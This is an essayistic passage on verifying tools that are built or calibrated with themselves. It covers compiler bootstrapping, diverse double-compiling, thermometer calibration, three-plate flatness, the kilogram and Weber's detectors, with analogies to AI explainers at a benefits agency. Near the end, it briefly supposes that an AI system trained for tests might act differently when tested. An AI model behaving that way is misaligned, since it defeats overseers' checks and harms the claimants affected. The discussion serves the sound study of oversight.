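Jansen's thesis extended the method to NixOS, a Linux distribution whose packages come from a collection called Nixpkgs, and also covered the kernel. The first of its two seeds is a 512-byte program that a computer can start directly from disk without an operating system. From this the machine builds TinyCC, then a small Unix-like kernel called Fiwix, then GCC, then Linux. The second seed, of 256 bytes, starts the chain that builds the NixOS packages.

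Three successful runs on a virtual machine took between 17 hours 3 minutes and 17 hours 43 minutes to rebuild an operating system from almost nothing. The chain also ran on a physical laptop, although its last step failed there without an internet connection.

Jansen acknowledges three gaps in the thesis. The basic NixOS system still used a Rust compiler that came from ready-made executables. People also had to prepare the disk on an existing computer, and the method could not cover the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. An attack through the firmware seemed more realistic to Jansen than one through the computer used to prepare the disk.

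Some source files had disappeared from their web addresses, and others had changed and no longer matched their recorded fingerprints, so the first version of the chain finished only with manual intervention. Jansen recovered some files from the Nix project's store of built packages, then rewrote the chain to work offline from saved copies. The recovery therefore needed a large archive of old source code as well as the 512-byte seed. Without that archive, it would have stopped at the first missing file.

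The thesis used a modified copy of Nixpkgs. According to a later post in a forum thread with the same title, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, developers had accepted a full-source bootstrap into Nixpkgs itself. This gives ordinary users a C toolchain that begins with hex0, but it does not cover every language. In July 2026, Zakaria wrote in *Nix finally has a source-bootstrapped OpenJDK* that Nixpkgs still relied on many prebuilt executables, including the one it uses to build Java.

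### Old software or new software

Once people have a working C compiler, they can bootstrap a self-hosting compiler for another language in two ways, which Courant and colleagues call archaeological and tailored. The archaeological approach is to find old versions of the compiler, or abandoned rivals, that do not need the missing executable, and get them running again. The tailored approach is to write a new, crude implementation that only has to compile the real compiler once.

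Java's compiler is itself a Java program, and it runs on a virtual machine that needs a library also written in Java, so no maintained Java development kit (JDK) can be built without another JDK. In 2017 Ricardo Wurmus, a Guix developer, found a way around this using old software. His route begins with Jikes, an old Java compiler written in C++. Jikes compiles version 0.93 of a free Java library, the last version that Jikes can handle. With that library, an old virtual machine called JamVM can run Java programs, including a newer compiler. Later steps rebuild these parts in newer versions until they can build a release of Java 7.

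After that, each version builds the next, from 7 to 25, which makes nineteen complete JDK builds. To measure how much this adds to the build, Zakaria removed the Java steps from the full graph of build steps and counted the other steps that were no longer needed. In the version built from source, 876 steps, about a quarter of the total, existed only because of the Java loop. The usual version, which downloads a 135 MB JDK and uses it to build the new one, had 2 such steps.

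So the loop in Java delays recovery without blocking it, and almost all of the delay is computer time. The human work was discovering which forgotten programs fit together. But the path depends on software that nobody maintains, and every new release adds at least one step.

In the Camlboot project, Courant and colleagues took the tailored approach to OCaml. They wrote an OCaml interpreter, a program that runs source code directly instead of translating it first. To avoid creating a new circular dependence, they wrote the interpreter in a small subset of OCaml and wrote a compiler for that subset in Scheme. The Scheme program compiles the interpreter, the interpreter runs the official OCaml compiler from its source code, and the official compiler compiles itself.

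They saved a great deal of work by having the interpreter ignore types, which help to catch mistakes in an OCaml program but do not affect what a correct program does when it runs. The interpreter could also be extremely slow, because it has to produce only one working compiler, which can then replace it. In one measurement, the official compiler ran 27,500 times slower inside the interpreter than it does normally. Yet the whole chain finished in under four hours on a developer's machine, compared with 1 minute 42 seconds for an ordinary build.

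The final design took about two person-months, not counting the earlier designs the team had abandoned. Even counting those, this is little effort to stop depending on an executable that OCaml developers had passed from version to version. The work also produced a short, readable account of how a large part of the language behaves, which is useful in itself. The Java chain produced a working JDK but no comparable explanation of Java.

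The two methods can be combined. For Rust, John Hodge wrote mrustc, a partial implementation in C++ that skips one of the language's most demanding checks. It could build a version of the official compiler from November 2019, after which every later version had to be built in order up to the current one. In 2022 Courant and colleagues estimated that the full process takes one or two days of computing. Writing a compiler for this purpose avoids the need to revive old software, but unless someone keeps it up to date, the chain of later versions to build grows longer, as with Java.

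### Checking one compiler with another

The maintainers of OCaml had no reason to replace their fast compiler with a crude one. Camlboot was still valuable to them, because a second compiler makes it possible to test the first for Thompson's flaw. Wheeler calls the method diverse double-compiling. For a compiler that builds itself, as Courant and colleagues applied it, the steps are:

1. Compile the official source code with the official executable, and check that the result is identical to that executable.
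2. Compile the same source code with the independent compiler. This gives a second working copy of the official compiler.
3. Use the second copy to compile the official source code once more, and compare the result with the official executable, bit for bit.

The first step checks that the official build is repeatable, which the later comparison depends on. It can't detect an attack on its own, because an altered compiler would also reproduce itself perfectly.

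The copy from the second step will probably look very different from the official executable, since the independent compiler may translate the same instructions inefficiently. But both are versions of the same source program, so they should behave the same way and produce identical output when given the same input in the third step. If the official executable contained a hidden, self-copying addition, the copy made in the first step would have it too. Unless the independent compiler had also inserted it, the final copy would lack it and the comparison would fail.

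Wheeler proved formally that, under certain assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to its source code. He tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. Courant and colleagues applied it to OCaml 4.07, found that the files matched, and concluded that the official executable was free of Thompson's attack.

That conclusion relies on the builds being deterministic, with the same input always giving the same output, and on the independent compiler translating the source correctly and not carrying the same flaw. Camlboot itself ran on existing Scheme and C software. To defeat the test, an attacker would have had to corrupt those tools as well, in a way that planted the same addition in OCaml, which is far-fetched but possible. If somebody had built Camlboot with the official OCaml executable, the test would have lost most of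 its value, because one corruption could have reached both sides of the comparison.

A failed match is harder to interpret, because it might come from an attack, a bug that reproduces itself, or just a date stamp that differs between builds. Wheeler thanks a colleague for helping with many attempts on GCC that should have worked but did not, and for helping to find out why. A successful match does not show that the source code is safe. Jansen recalls the attack on xz-utils, a widely used compression tool. An attacker hid malicious code in the project's public repository, and nobody spotted it until a developer noticed an affected machine behaving oddly. Diverse double-compiling would still confirm that an executable matched such source code.

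Camlboot is a very poor working tool but an excellent independent check, far stronger than the clerk's paper files. A bit-for-bit match is nearly conclusive because only one output is correct. But two honest explanations of why a benefits agency refused a claim could differ in almost every word, so a test that required two AI explainers to match exactly would reject nearly all their explanations.

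### Haskell and RISC-V

These methods have not yet worked for GHC, Haskell's main compiler. Wurmus (2017), in *Bootstrapping Haskell*, found that every public release back to 1996 needs an earlier GHC. Some releases include C code that GHC generated, which any C compiler can build. Wurmus did not accept this as a solution, because generated code is not normally source code in the sense of code written for people to read.

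Wurmus turned instead to older Haskell software. Hugs, an interpreter written in C, could run the old compiler nhc98, though it cannot run GHC because it cannot handle the circular references between parts of GHC. He hoped to run nhc98 in Hugs and have it compile its own source into a program that no longer needed Hugs. He would then use that program to build an early GHC, and from there build successively later versions.

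After more than two hours, his laptop had compiled the standard library that nhc98 needs, but the next tools he built crashed as soon as they started. He followed the fault into the part of nhc98 that executes compiled programs, fixed one likely error and ran into another. He wrote that he did not fully understand how that part was supposed to work. Other users had reported similar crashes, and one suggested cause was a change in how newer versions of GCC arrange data in memory. An older GCC might have helped, but he had tried only one version. It was also unclear whether a working nhc98 could have built any version of GHC.

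Courant and colleagues still listed GHC as an unsolved case in 2022. In *More thoughts on a bootstrappable GHC*, Breitner later explained that modern GHC uses several advanced language features that Hugs lacks, and that simple rewriting can't remove some of them. He suggested starting with version 7.0.4 or earlier, from before GHC's developers first used one of these features in 2011, and then either extending Hugs or rewriting the difficult code. As an experiment, he combined nearly all of GHC into a single file of 680,000 lines. He planned to publicise these ideas, then "let it sit and hope someone else will pick it up".

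He took the question to a Haskell forum, where *What's needed to bootstrap GHC with hugs?* opens by noting that GHC still has no bootstrappable build. The discussion produced proposals but no finished chain. The most promising proposal uses MicroHs, a newer Haskell compiler. According to a later post in the thread, MicroHs can build itself with a C compiler and a bundled file of low-level code. The poster suggests looking for a version of GHC that MicroHs can compile and that can also compile MicroHs. The bundled file might count as an opaque seed by Wurmus's strict standard, although people could then try to check it by diverse double-compiling.

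None of this shows that GHC's loop prevents recovery. Courant and colleagues observe that the problem would be trivial with unlimited labour, because somebody could rewrite the compiler in C. Haskell would probably take more work than OCaml did, because the type of a Haskell expression can determine which code runs, so even a crude implementation must work out the types.

Hardly anyone needs to rebuild GHC from a small seed, either. Working copies are easy to find, and people use them even to bring the compiler to new kinds of processor. Debian Wiki's *Bootstrapping GHC for a new architecture* describes how to do this by cross-compilation, in which a compiler on one machine produces programs for another. The operational loop therefore causes little trouble for GHC, while the epistemic loop remains open. The rebuild is better described as unfunded than as blocked. If every copy of GHC disappeared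 tomorrow, companies that depend on Haskell would presumably pay for the work, though they would have to wait for the result.

A chain of compilers can fail on a newer processor family, such as RISC-V, even when every compiler in it is still available. The Guix chain passes through GCC 2.95.3, which is old enough for TinyCC to build but does not support RISC-V. According to Guix, GCC gained RISC-V support only in version 7.5.0, which needs a C++ compiler to build. Someone working only on a RISC-V machine would have no GCC version to use between the two.

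The developers are filling the gap by adding RISC-V support to older compilers. Ekaitz Zarraga added it to GCC 4.6.5, which can be built without a C++ compiler, and to the TinyCC used in the chain. Others improved MesCC so that it could build this version of GCC directly. NLnet funded the work to shorten the delay in supporting RISC-V. It was unfinished when Guix made its announcement, and the later forum posts about Nixpkgs describe RISC-V support there as very experimental. A builder who also has an x86 machine could avoid much of the difficulty by cross-compiling. Jansen used this method to make a NixOS installer for a Raspberry Pi, which has an ARM processor.

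### What the source code supplied

The people who built these chains always had working compilers. They wrote and debugged their tiny tools on modern computers, with help from search engines, archives and colleagues. Jansen, for instance, developed part of the NixOS chain on an ordinary NixOS machine, and discovered only later that one step failed under the more primitive kernel the chain would use. Developing the chain relied on a modern system that the finished chain does not need. A society that had lost its compilers could follow the Guix recipe if it still had the recipe, the source files and a suitable machine. Working out the recipe without a compiler would be much harder, and none of these projects attempted it.

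They also had source code. Courant and colleagues loosely define it as the documents designed for people to understand the program, and every link in every chain consists of such documents. The comments beside the bytes of hex0 explain what each instruction is for. A trained reader can learn from the official OCaml source how the compiler is meant to translate a program. But people had no assurance that the executable matched its source, and no way to build the executable without relying on the executable itself. They recovered a trustworthy build of a program whose explanation they already had.

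Rebuilding the agency's AI would not give the minister the explanation she is missing. If her engineers could rebuild it bit for bit from its original data and training programs, on computers they trusted, they would know that nobody had tampered with it since it was trained. But the rebuilt system would refuse the same claimants for the same unknown reasons, because its developers had trained it on examples and had never written those reasons down. Even readable source code is not always enough to understand a program, as Wurmus found with nhc98. He had all of the code and could watch the program fail one instruction at a time, but he still needed someone who remembered how it was supposed to work.

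## Instruments calibrated by other instruments

The compiler builders could compare two files bit by bit because they knew the files ought to be identical. People who make measuring instruments rarely know the correct result beforehand. Anyone with some skill can build a thermometer, so there is hardly any operational loop, but the epistemic loop is severe because people need to know the true temperature to test a thermometer, and they can learn it only from a thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, examined how scientists dealt with this problem.

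### Thermometers without a true temperature

Nobody observes temperature directly as a number. People observe something else, such as the length of a column of mercury, and work out the temperature from it. Course slides on Chang's book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, put the difficulty in symbols. To measure a quantity X by way of an observable quantity Y, people need a law

X = f(Y)

that converts one into the other. They cannot find or test the form of f by experiment, because they would have to know X as well as Y, and X is what they are trying to measure.

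The choice of liquid made a large difference. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer 26°C, although all three agreed at 0°C and 100°C. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, for instance, should reach a temperature halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boiled at 80 degrees, a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees gave 38.6 with mercury, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water. He concluded that mercury was the natural choice.

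De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. He could not check this assumption without a thermometer he already trusted. René-Just Haüy argued in 1803 that the real temperatures of such water mixtures were lower than De Luc had calculated, and John Dalton argued in 1808 that they were higher. Both reasoned from theories in which heat was a material substance, and physicists later abandoned those theories.

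The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published a test in 1847 that needed almost no theory of heat. He asked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then all thermometers of that type must at least give the same reading in the same circumstances. Chang calls this requirement comparability. Mercury failed it, because the readings depended on the glass around the mercury:

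| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

Regnault then compared two air thermometers that he had filled to quite different densities. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees between 0°C and about 340°C. Not all other gases behaved like air. At around 320°C, a thermometer containing a sulphurous gas read nearly 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer. From then on he used only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

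If Regnault had compared only mercury thermometers made from the same glass, they would probably have agreed closely, and mercury would have passed his test. The test worked because he varied the glass, a source of error that thermometers of the same make share.

Regnault's air thermometer retained a little of the circularity he was trying to escape. Some of the air sat in thin connecting tubes, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, which his own results had discredited. Chang defends this because the tubes held little air, so an error there hardly affected the result, and because mercury was fairly reliable at the modest temperatures involved. He also argues that the test depended only on whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had arrived at them. An untrustworthy instrument can therefore help to establish a better one if its errors have little effect on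 the comparison.

Comparability is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. It assumes that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation, a principle that Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify. Two types of thermometer might each pass the test and still disagree, or no type might pass. All air thermometers could also share the same distortion. The NYU slides on a later chapter point out that Regnault showed only that air thermometers agreed, not that air expands linearly with temperature. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that he could always have varied something else, so he eventually had to rely on trained judgement that the agreement was good enough.

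### Improving a standard by using it

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People begin with a system of knowledge that they suspect is imperfect, use it to make a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. Touch was good enough to show that a liquid expands when it gets warmer. People could then build simple devices that showed whether one thing was hotter than another, and these devices revealed cases in which touch was misleading. Chang compares this to using his scratched spectacles to see the scratches on them.

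Another set of NYU slides illustrates the method and its limits. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of fluids, but the container also gave off or absorbed heat. Starting with the container at the mixture's temperature would remove the error, but he did not yet know that temperature. Chang suggests starting with a guess, measuring the mixture, bringing the container to the measured temperature and repeating.

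Suppose that someone mixes two parts of water at 20°C with one part at 80°C, which would settle at 40°C if the container had no effect. The container accounts for a tenth of the total capacity to hold heat. If T(n) is the container's temperature at the start of round n, the mixture settles at

T(n+1) = 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × T(n)

If the first guess is 50°C, the rounds give 41°C, then 40.1°C, then 40.01°C. The error shrinks tenfold each time, and a different first guess would lead to the same answer.

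Now suppose the thermometer always reads two degrees too high. The experimenter will see 43°C, then 42.1°C, then 42.01°C, with the readings settling at 42°C just as smoothly. Repetition removes the container's error because each round changes the container's temperature and leaves a smaller error than the one before, but it cannot remove an error that is the same in every round. Similarly, an AI system that revises its own explanation many times may still be misreading a rule when the text stops changing.

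To find the thermometer's error, people need something that does not share it. They faced this problem with very high temperatures, where ordinary thermometers melt or boil. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his scale put red heat much too high. According to Chang, the standards his critics preferred were each as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. One critic's method might rely on the time an object took to cool, and another's on the expansion of air. Neither method rested on a proven law, but if both laws were wrong, it would be surprising for them to be wrong by the same amount.

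### Three plates and no flat reference

Engineers had a similar problem with flat surfaces. They check whether a metal plate is flat by comparing it with one known to be flat, so somebody had to make the first flat plate without a reference. Hackaday's *When Nearly Flat Isn't Really Flat* (2023) credits the solution, the three-plate method, to the nineteenth-century engineer Joseph Whitworth. An engineer coats one plate with blue dye, rubs another against it, and cuts down the high spots, where the dye has worn away. Repeating this with every pair among three plates slowly makes all three flat, without precision tools.

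Two plates would not be enough. Let a be the height of plate A above a perfectly flat surface at some point, with a negative number for a hollow, and let b be the same for plate B. The plates touch everywhere if

a + b = 0

which is true if both are flat, but also if A bulges by 3 micrometres where B is hollow by 3. A third plate, C, rules this out. To fit the bulging plate A, it would have to be hollow, and to fit the hollow plate B, it would have to bulge. In symbols, the three fits require

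a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = c. The third equation then becomes 2a = 0, so a, b and c are all zero.

The engineer also has to decide which plate to cut. Chest of Books' *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, from an old workshop manual, covers the case in which two plates touch in the middle but not around the edges. The worker takes a little off the middle of each, because there is no reason yet to think one is less flat than the other.

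It is tempting to conclude that three AI explainers could correct one another in the same way. But the plates work because pressing two surfaces together adds their errors, so two plates with the same bulge do not fit. Comparing the readings of two thermometers, or the reports of two AI systems, subtracts their errors. Agreement among three of them then means only that

a − b = 0, b − c = 0 and a − c = 0

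and any error satisfies these equations as long as all three have it, as with the explainers that shared a blind spot.

There is one kind of error for which the plates have this weakness too. An engineer has to turn one plate over to press it against another, which swaps its left and right sides. If x measures the distance to the right of the centre and y the distance upwards, the exact condition for a fit is

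a(x, y) + b(−x, y) = 0

Suppose all three plates have the same twist, with two diagonally opposite corners raised and the other two lowered. The height at each point is kxy, where k is a small number. When one plate lies face down on another, the raised corners of one meet the lowered corners of the other, so their heights cancel at every point, since kxy + k(−x)y = 0. All three pairs fit perfectly even though none of the plates is flat.

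Turning one plate by 90 degrees reveals the twist. The raised corners of the two plates now meet, the errors add up to 2kxy, and the plates rock. Turning it by 180 degrees would reveal nothing, because a half-turn only swaps the plate's two raised corners. Claudio HG raised this point on a hobby forum, in *Help with Whitworth (three plates) method*, and noted that Whitworth's own paper mentions flipping the plates but not a quarter-turn. A finer pattern, with four high and four low regions around the plate, would also go undetected after quarter-turns and show up only at some other angle, such as 45 degrees.

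Even with three plates, engineers can miss an error that all the plates share, unless they change the comparison so that the error no longer cancels out. Regnault did something similar when he changed the glass. An institution that relies on several related AI systems would need a test that, like the quarter-turn, makes their common mistake show up as a mismatch. In the benefits agency, the clerk's paper files could provide one.

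### The kilogram and its copies

From 1889 until 2019, a kilogram was the mass of one metal cylinder, the international prototype, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept near Paris. Countries held copies made of the same platinum-iridium alloy and occasionally sent them to be weighed against the prototype. Over about a century, the masses of the prototype and most of its copies drifted apart by tens of micrograms.

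The prototype's mass was one kilogram by definition, so officially the copies had become heavier. The physical cause might have been in the prototype, in the copies or in both, but weighing them against each other could show only the difference between them. A change that affected all the cylinders equally would not have shown up. Making more copies would not have solved this, because they would have been made of the same alloy, with the same unknown tendency to drift.

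Metrologists, the scientists who specialise in measurement, therefore decided to define the kilogram by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics that never changes as far as anyone knows. Before they could do this, they had to measure the constant very accurately in terms of the old kilogram. They used two methods:

- A Kibble balance, formerly called a watt balance, weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. Researchers relate that force to the Planck constant through electrical measurements.
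- In the X-ray crystal density method, researchers make a nearly perfect sphere of silicon and work out how many atoms it contains from its volume and the spacing of its atoms. Known relations between atomic masses and other constants then give the Planck constant.

The balance and the sphere could be affected by different errors, such as a faulty voltage measurement in the balance or an overlooked layer of oxide on the sphere. But both methods depended on the old prototype, because researchers had to know the masses of their test objects in kilograms.

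BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 14th CCM* (2013) set out the conditions for the change. The CCM, the international committee responsible for mass measurement, asked for consistent values of the Planck constant from at least three independent experiments, which had to include both methods. Each experiment needed a relative uncertainty of no more than 5 parts in 100 million (50 micrograms for a one-kilogram mass), and at least one had to reach 2 parts in 100 million (20 micrograms). The committee also required the laboratories to compare their mass standards as directly as possible with the prototype. This comparison addressed the one input that all the experiments shared.

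Four years later, the committee declared these conditions met in BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 16th CCM* (2017) and recommended going ahead. But the same document reports that the most recent of the high-precision results did not pass the standard chi-squared test of consistency, which compares the spread among results with the spread expected from their stated uncertainties. Failing it suggests that at least one laboratory had overlooked an error or understated its uncertainty. The 2013 text had called for "consistent values", but the 2017 list of conditions met omits the word "consistent".

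Overconfidence of this sort is an old problem. Youden observed in *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants* that a laboratory often bases its stated error on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series can show how much the readings scatter, but it can't reveal a mistake built into those conditions, because the mistake affects every reading in the same way.

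The committee expected the agreed value of the constant to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. It also asked laboratories that can produce the new kilogram themselves to adopt a consensus value, based on regular comparisons among them, until their results agreed within their uncertainties. This was reasonable, because a discrepancy of some tens of micrograms matters to very few people, and the committee had published it and planned further comparisons to reduce it. The laboratories at least knew they had an error to look for, because they had two methods that could disagree.

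When the new definition of the kilogram took effect in May 2019, the prototype became an ordinary piece of metal whose mass people have to measure, and they can now find out whether it is changing. This is a clear case of epistemic iteration, because metrologists used the prototype to establish a standard that could later show the prototype to be wrong.

### Weber's gravitational waves

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes. Ordinary light microscopes, fluorescence microscopes, electron microscopes and others show the same pattern of dense bodies in cells. These work by different physical processes, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) accepts this argument but calls it incomplete, because sometimes only one kind of instrument exists.

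This was the situation in 1969, when Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar hanging from a wire in a vacuum. A passing wave was supposed to make the bar vibrate very slightly, and crystals turned the vibration into an electrical signal. To exclude local disturbances, he ran bars in two widely separated places and counted only the signal peaks that appeared in both at once. He reported about seven a day. According to Franklin (*Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, 2010), that was roughly a thousand times more than calculations from Einstein's theory allowed.

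Six other groups built detectors and found no gravitational waves. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics also found fault with five of them. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the scientists during the dispute, used the case in *Changing Order* (1985) to describe what he called the experimenters' regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. They can only tell whether a detector is good by checking that it gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether there are waves to detect.

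For many instruments, success is obvious. Collins had also studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser, and nobody doubted that a laser worked once it could vaporise concrete. Gravitational wave detectors offered no such obvious sign of success. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten lists the criteria scientists told Collins they used to judge each other's experiments, which included personality, nationality and the prestige of a university. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish whether a finding was valid. Feiten objects that scientists' use of other criteria does not show that scientific ones were unavailable.

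Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, argued that Weber's critics had independent ways to test whether their detectors worked, and had used them. The critics sent pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them. Weber's preferred method of analysis failed to detect such pulses, both when Weber used it and when his critics did. The critics also exchanged data and computer programs, checked one another's results, and ran Weber's method on their own data without finding any gravitational waves.

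The pulses mattered because all six experiments had produced null results, which can mean either that the effect is absent or that the instrument cannot detect it. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) discusses this problem across the history of physics. Physicists most often tell the two apart with a surrogate signal, an artificial version of the effect they are looking for. An AI explainer's report that it found no faults is also a null result, and planting known faults in a system is equivalent to injecting a pulse.

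Collins replies in *Paper 3*, his own summary of the chapter, that people could have argued about whether the surrogate really imitates a gravitational wave. The critics used an electrostatic pulse, which pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar. One researcher raised this objection and tried to calibrate his detector with a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks Weber weakened his position by agreeing to the electrostatic test and could have held out longer if he had refused.

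He is right that the test relied on an assumption. But rejecting it would have committed Weber to another testable claim, that his bar responded strongly to gravitational waves and hardly at all to an ordinary push of the same energy. Weber had suggested that energy stored in the metal might amplify a wave, and Ronald Drever and his colleagues looked for this effect. For two months they sent pulses too weak to detect into their own bar, and none became detectable. They also sent in trains of five equal pulses, reasoning that the first would use up some of the stored energy and appear larger than the last, but saw no significant difference. Weber could have kept inventing explanations, but each one gave his critics something new to test.

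Nora Mills Boyd argues in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that calibration need not be circular, because the test signal is different from the signal the experiment is designed to detect. Scientists still have to rely on earlier assumptions to interpret the test, but they accept these assumptions provisionally, until a result forces a change. Her account combines Franklin's defence of calibration with Chang's epistemic iteration. Franklin regards the Weber case as unusual because in most physics experiments there is little doubt that the test signal is a good substitute.

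A more basic weakness in Weber's evidence was that he relied on agreement between two detectors of the same kind whose records went through the same analysis. He admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences between them. Placing the detectors far apart protected against local disturbances, such as a passing lorry, but not against a mistake in the program. He also reported coincidences between two detectors when the readings had been taken four hours apart, so his analysis could find agreement where there was none.

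Copies were more useful to Weber's critics. Most of the other groups had changed his design, which gave him an excuse when they found nothing. Kafka and Schnupp built their detector to be as similar to his as possible and still found no waves, even with a close approximation to his method of analysis. Copies that agree may share an error, but if they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and their common design cannot be the whole explanation.

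By 1975 almost all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins, in *Paper 2*, attributes this to strong public statements about results that were essentially ambivalent. Richard Garwin made the first unequivocal statement in print, and others followed. Collins denies that he ever accused the critics of being irrational. His account may well explain why the argument stopped when it did, but Franklin better answers whether the critics had good reason to reject the claim. No single test had broken the loop, but by then the critics had several separate lines of evidence, and Weber would have needed a separate excuse for each.

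Physicists detected gravitational waves on 14 September 2015 with the two detectors of the LIGO observatory in the United States, which were much more sensitive than Weber's. According to Centauri Dreams (2016), the detector at Livingston recorded the signal 7 milliseconds before the one at Hanford. The waves Weber reported would have had to be far stronger or more frequent, so this detection did not vindicate him. The agreement between the LIGO detectors is good evidence against a local disturbance. But the two share a design, as Weber's did, so physicists again have to depend on calibration for confidence in that design.

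### Quantities that stay the same

People learned what they wanted to know despite these epistemic loops, although escaping from them sometimes took decades. Their repeated corrections could converge because the thing they were measuring did not change while they improved their instruments. At the same pressure, water boiled at the same temperature for De Luc in 1772 as for Regnault in the 1840s. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2018) argues that successful measurement gives people limited but true knowledge of "fixed points" despite such loops.

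Even some quantities unrelated to AI lack this stability. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) notes that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not of quality of life, so Chang's method does not carry over directly to questionnaires about patients' lives. Explanations of why an agency refuses claims may have the same difficulty, since people can disagree about what counts as the reason.

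An AI system can also change during the investigation. If the agency's rules change every night, comparing Monday's explanation with Friday's files may show only that the rules are different. Freezing a copy of the system would solve this, at least while people study that copy.

Freezing the system would not help if its behaviour depends on whether somebody is testing it. Weber and his critics had a stake in the outcome of his experiments, but the waves did not depend on whether anyone was looking for them. Nor does a plate's twist depend on whether an engineer is checking it with blue dye. Developers, however, train AI systems to score well on tests, and this could unintentionally produce a system that handles test cases well and real cases badly. Collins's question about the electrostatic pulse then becomes much harder to answer, because a planted fault must be indistinguishable from a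 real one to the AI system under test as well as to the engineers who planted it.

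## Making chips with machines that contain chips

A compiler's operational loop rarely causes trouble because anyone can copy a compiler for free. Copying a chip, however, takes a factory. Engineers design a new chip with software that runs on existing ones. The lithography machines that print its pattern onto silicon contain chips, as do the machines that etch, inspect and test the result.

*Chipping In for Equipment Suppliers*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, reports that a typical processing machine needs about 100 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A machine that inspects wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which factories make chips, needs roughly 100 high-performance server chips. Equipment makers also buy sensors, memory, power-management chips and microcontrollers, small processors that each run a single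 device.

People cannot read the finished design either. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, has 57 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Someone who looked at one every second, without sleeping, would need about 1,800 years to see them all. Designers therefore rely on software to lay out the chip and check the layout.

Saying that people need chips to make chips can mean that today's chips descend from earlier ones, that a factory today needs some chips, or that it needs the most advanced ones. Descent isn't circular, because each generation of chips was made using earlier ones. A factory that needs some chips could restart with a box of old ones, unless it needs the most advanced chips. In that case, it could restart only with chips as good as the best it makes.

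### Drawing a processor in coloured pencil

In April 1969 Intel, then less than a year old, agreed to make a set of calculator chips for the Japanese firm Busicom. One of them became the 4004, which Intel advertised in 1971 as a computer on a chip. It had about 2,300 transistors. *History of 4004* (1996), by Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, describes how they designed it.

Federico Faggin, who led the work from April 1970, did most of the circuit design with a slide rule and graphs of how real transistors behaved. Intel had access to a shared mainframe through a terminal that printed ten characters a second, but discouraged him from using the mainframe because of the cost. Masatoshi Shima, a Busicom engineer, worked out the detailed logic. Three draughtsmen then drew the layout in coloured pencil on plastic film, at 500 times its real size. The chip measured 3 by 4 millimetres, so the drawing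 was 1.5 by 2 metres.

To turn the drawing into something a factory could use, cutters covered it with rubylith, a clear film with a thin red layer that peels off. They cut along the outlines and peeled away the unwanted red, using a separate sheet for each of the chip's six layers. A camera reduced each sheet to ten times the chip's size. A second optical step shrank the image to the chip's actual size and repeated it many times to make the mask, the stencil through which light reaches the wafer. mcpublic's *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor Turns 44* notes that people also checked that the layout obeyed the factory's design rules.

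The first 4004 wafers arrived at the end of December 1970, and Faggin found that none of the chips worked. Because he had supervised the whole layout, he needed only half an hour to work out that the factory had left out one of the layers. The next wafers, in January, worked apart from two minor bugs, and he had fully functional chips in March.

Intel could have used computers to design its chips in 1970, but Faggin mostly didn't need them. Designers came to depend more on software as chips outgrew the old methods. At first they used computers to store and correct drawings that people had made, and later programs placed and wired the transistors. For a while people still checked the result by eye. The Computer History Museum shows a plot of a later processor, the Am2901, that combines its mask layers in one picture. Modern chips have too many transistors to check this way. A drawing of the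 M1 Max that gave each transistor as much room as in the drawings of the 4004 would cover about 74 square kilometres, which is larger than Manhattan.

A small team could repeat most of the 4004's design steps today with little more than pencils, film, a knife and a good camera. Enthusiasts have recovered the chip's layout. According to OSNews' *SVG mask artwork for the 4004*, a reverse engineer, Christopher Tarnovski, donated high-resolution photographs of the chip, and Tim McNerney traced every wire and transistor from them in a drawing program. A patient person could trace the 2,300 transistors by hand instead.

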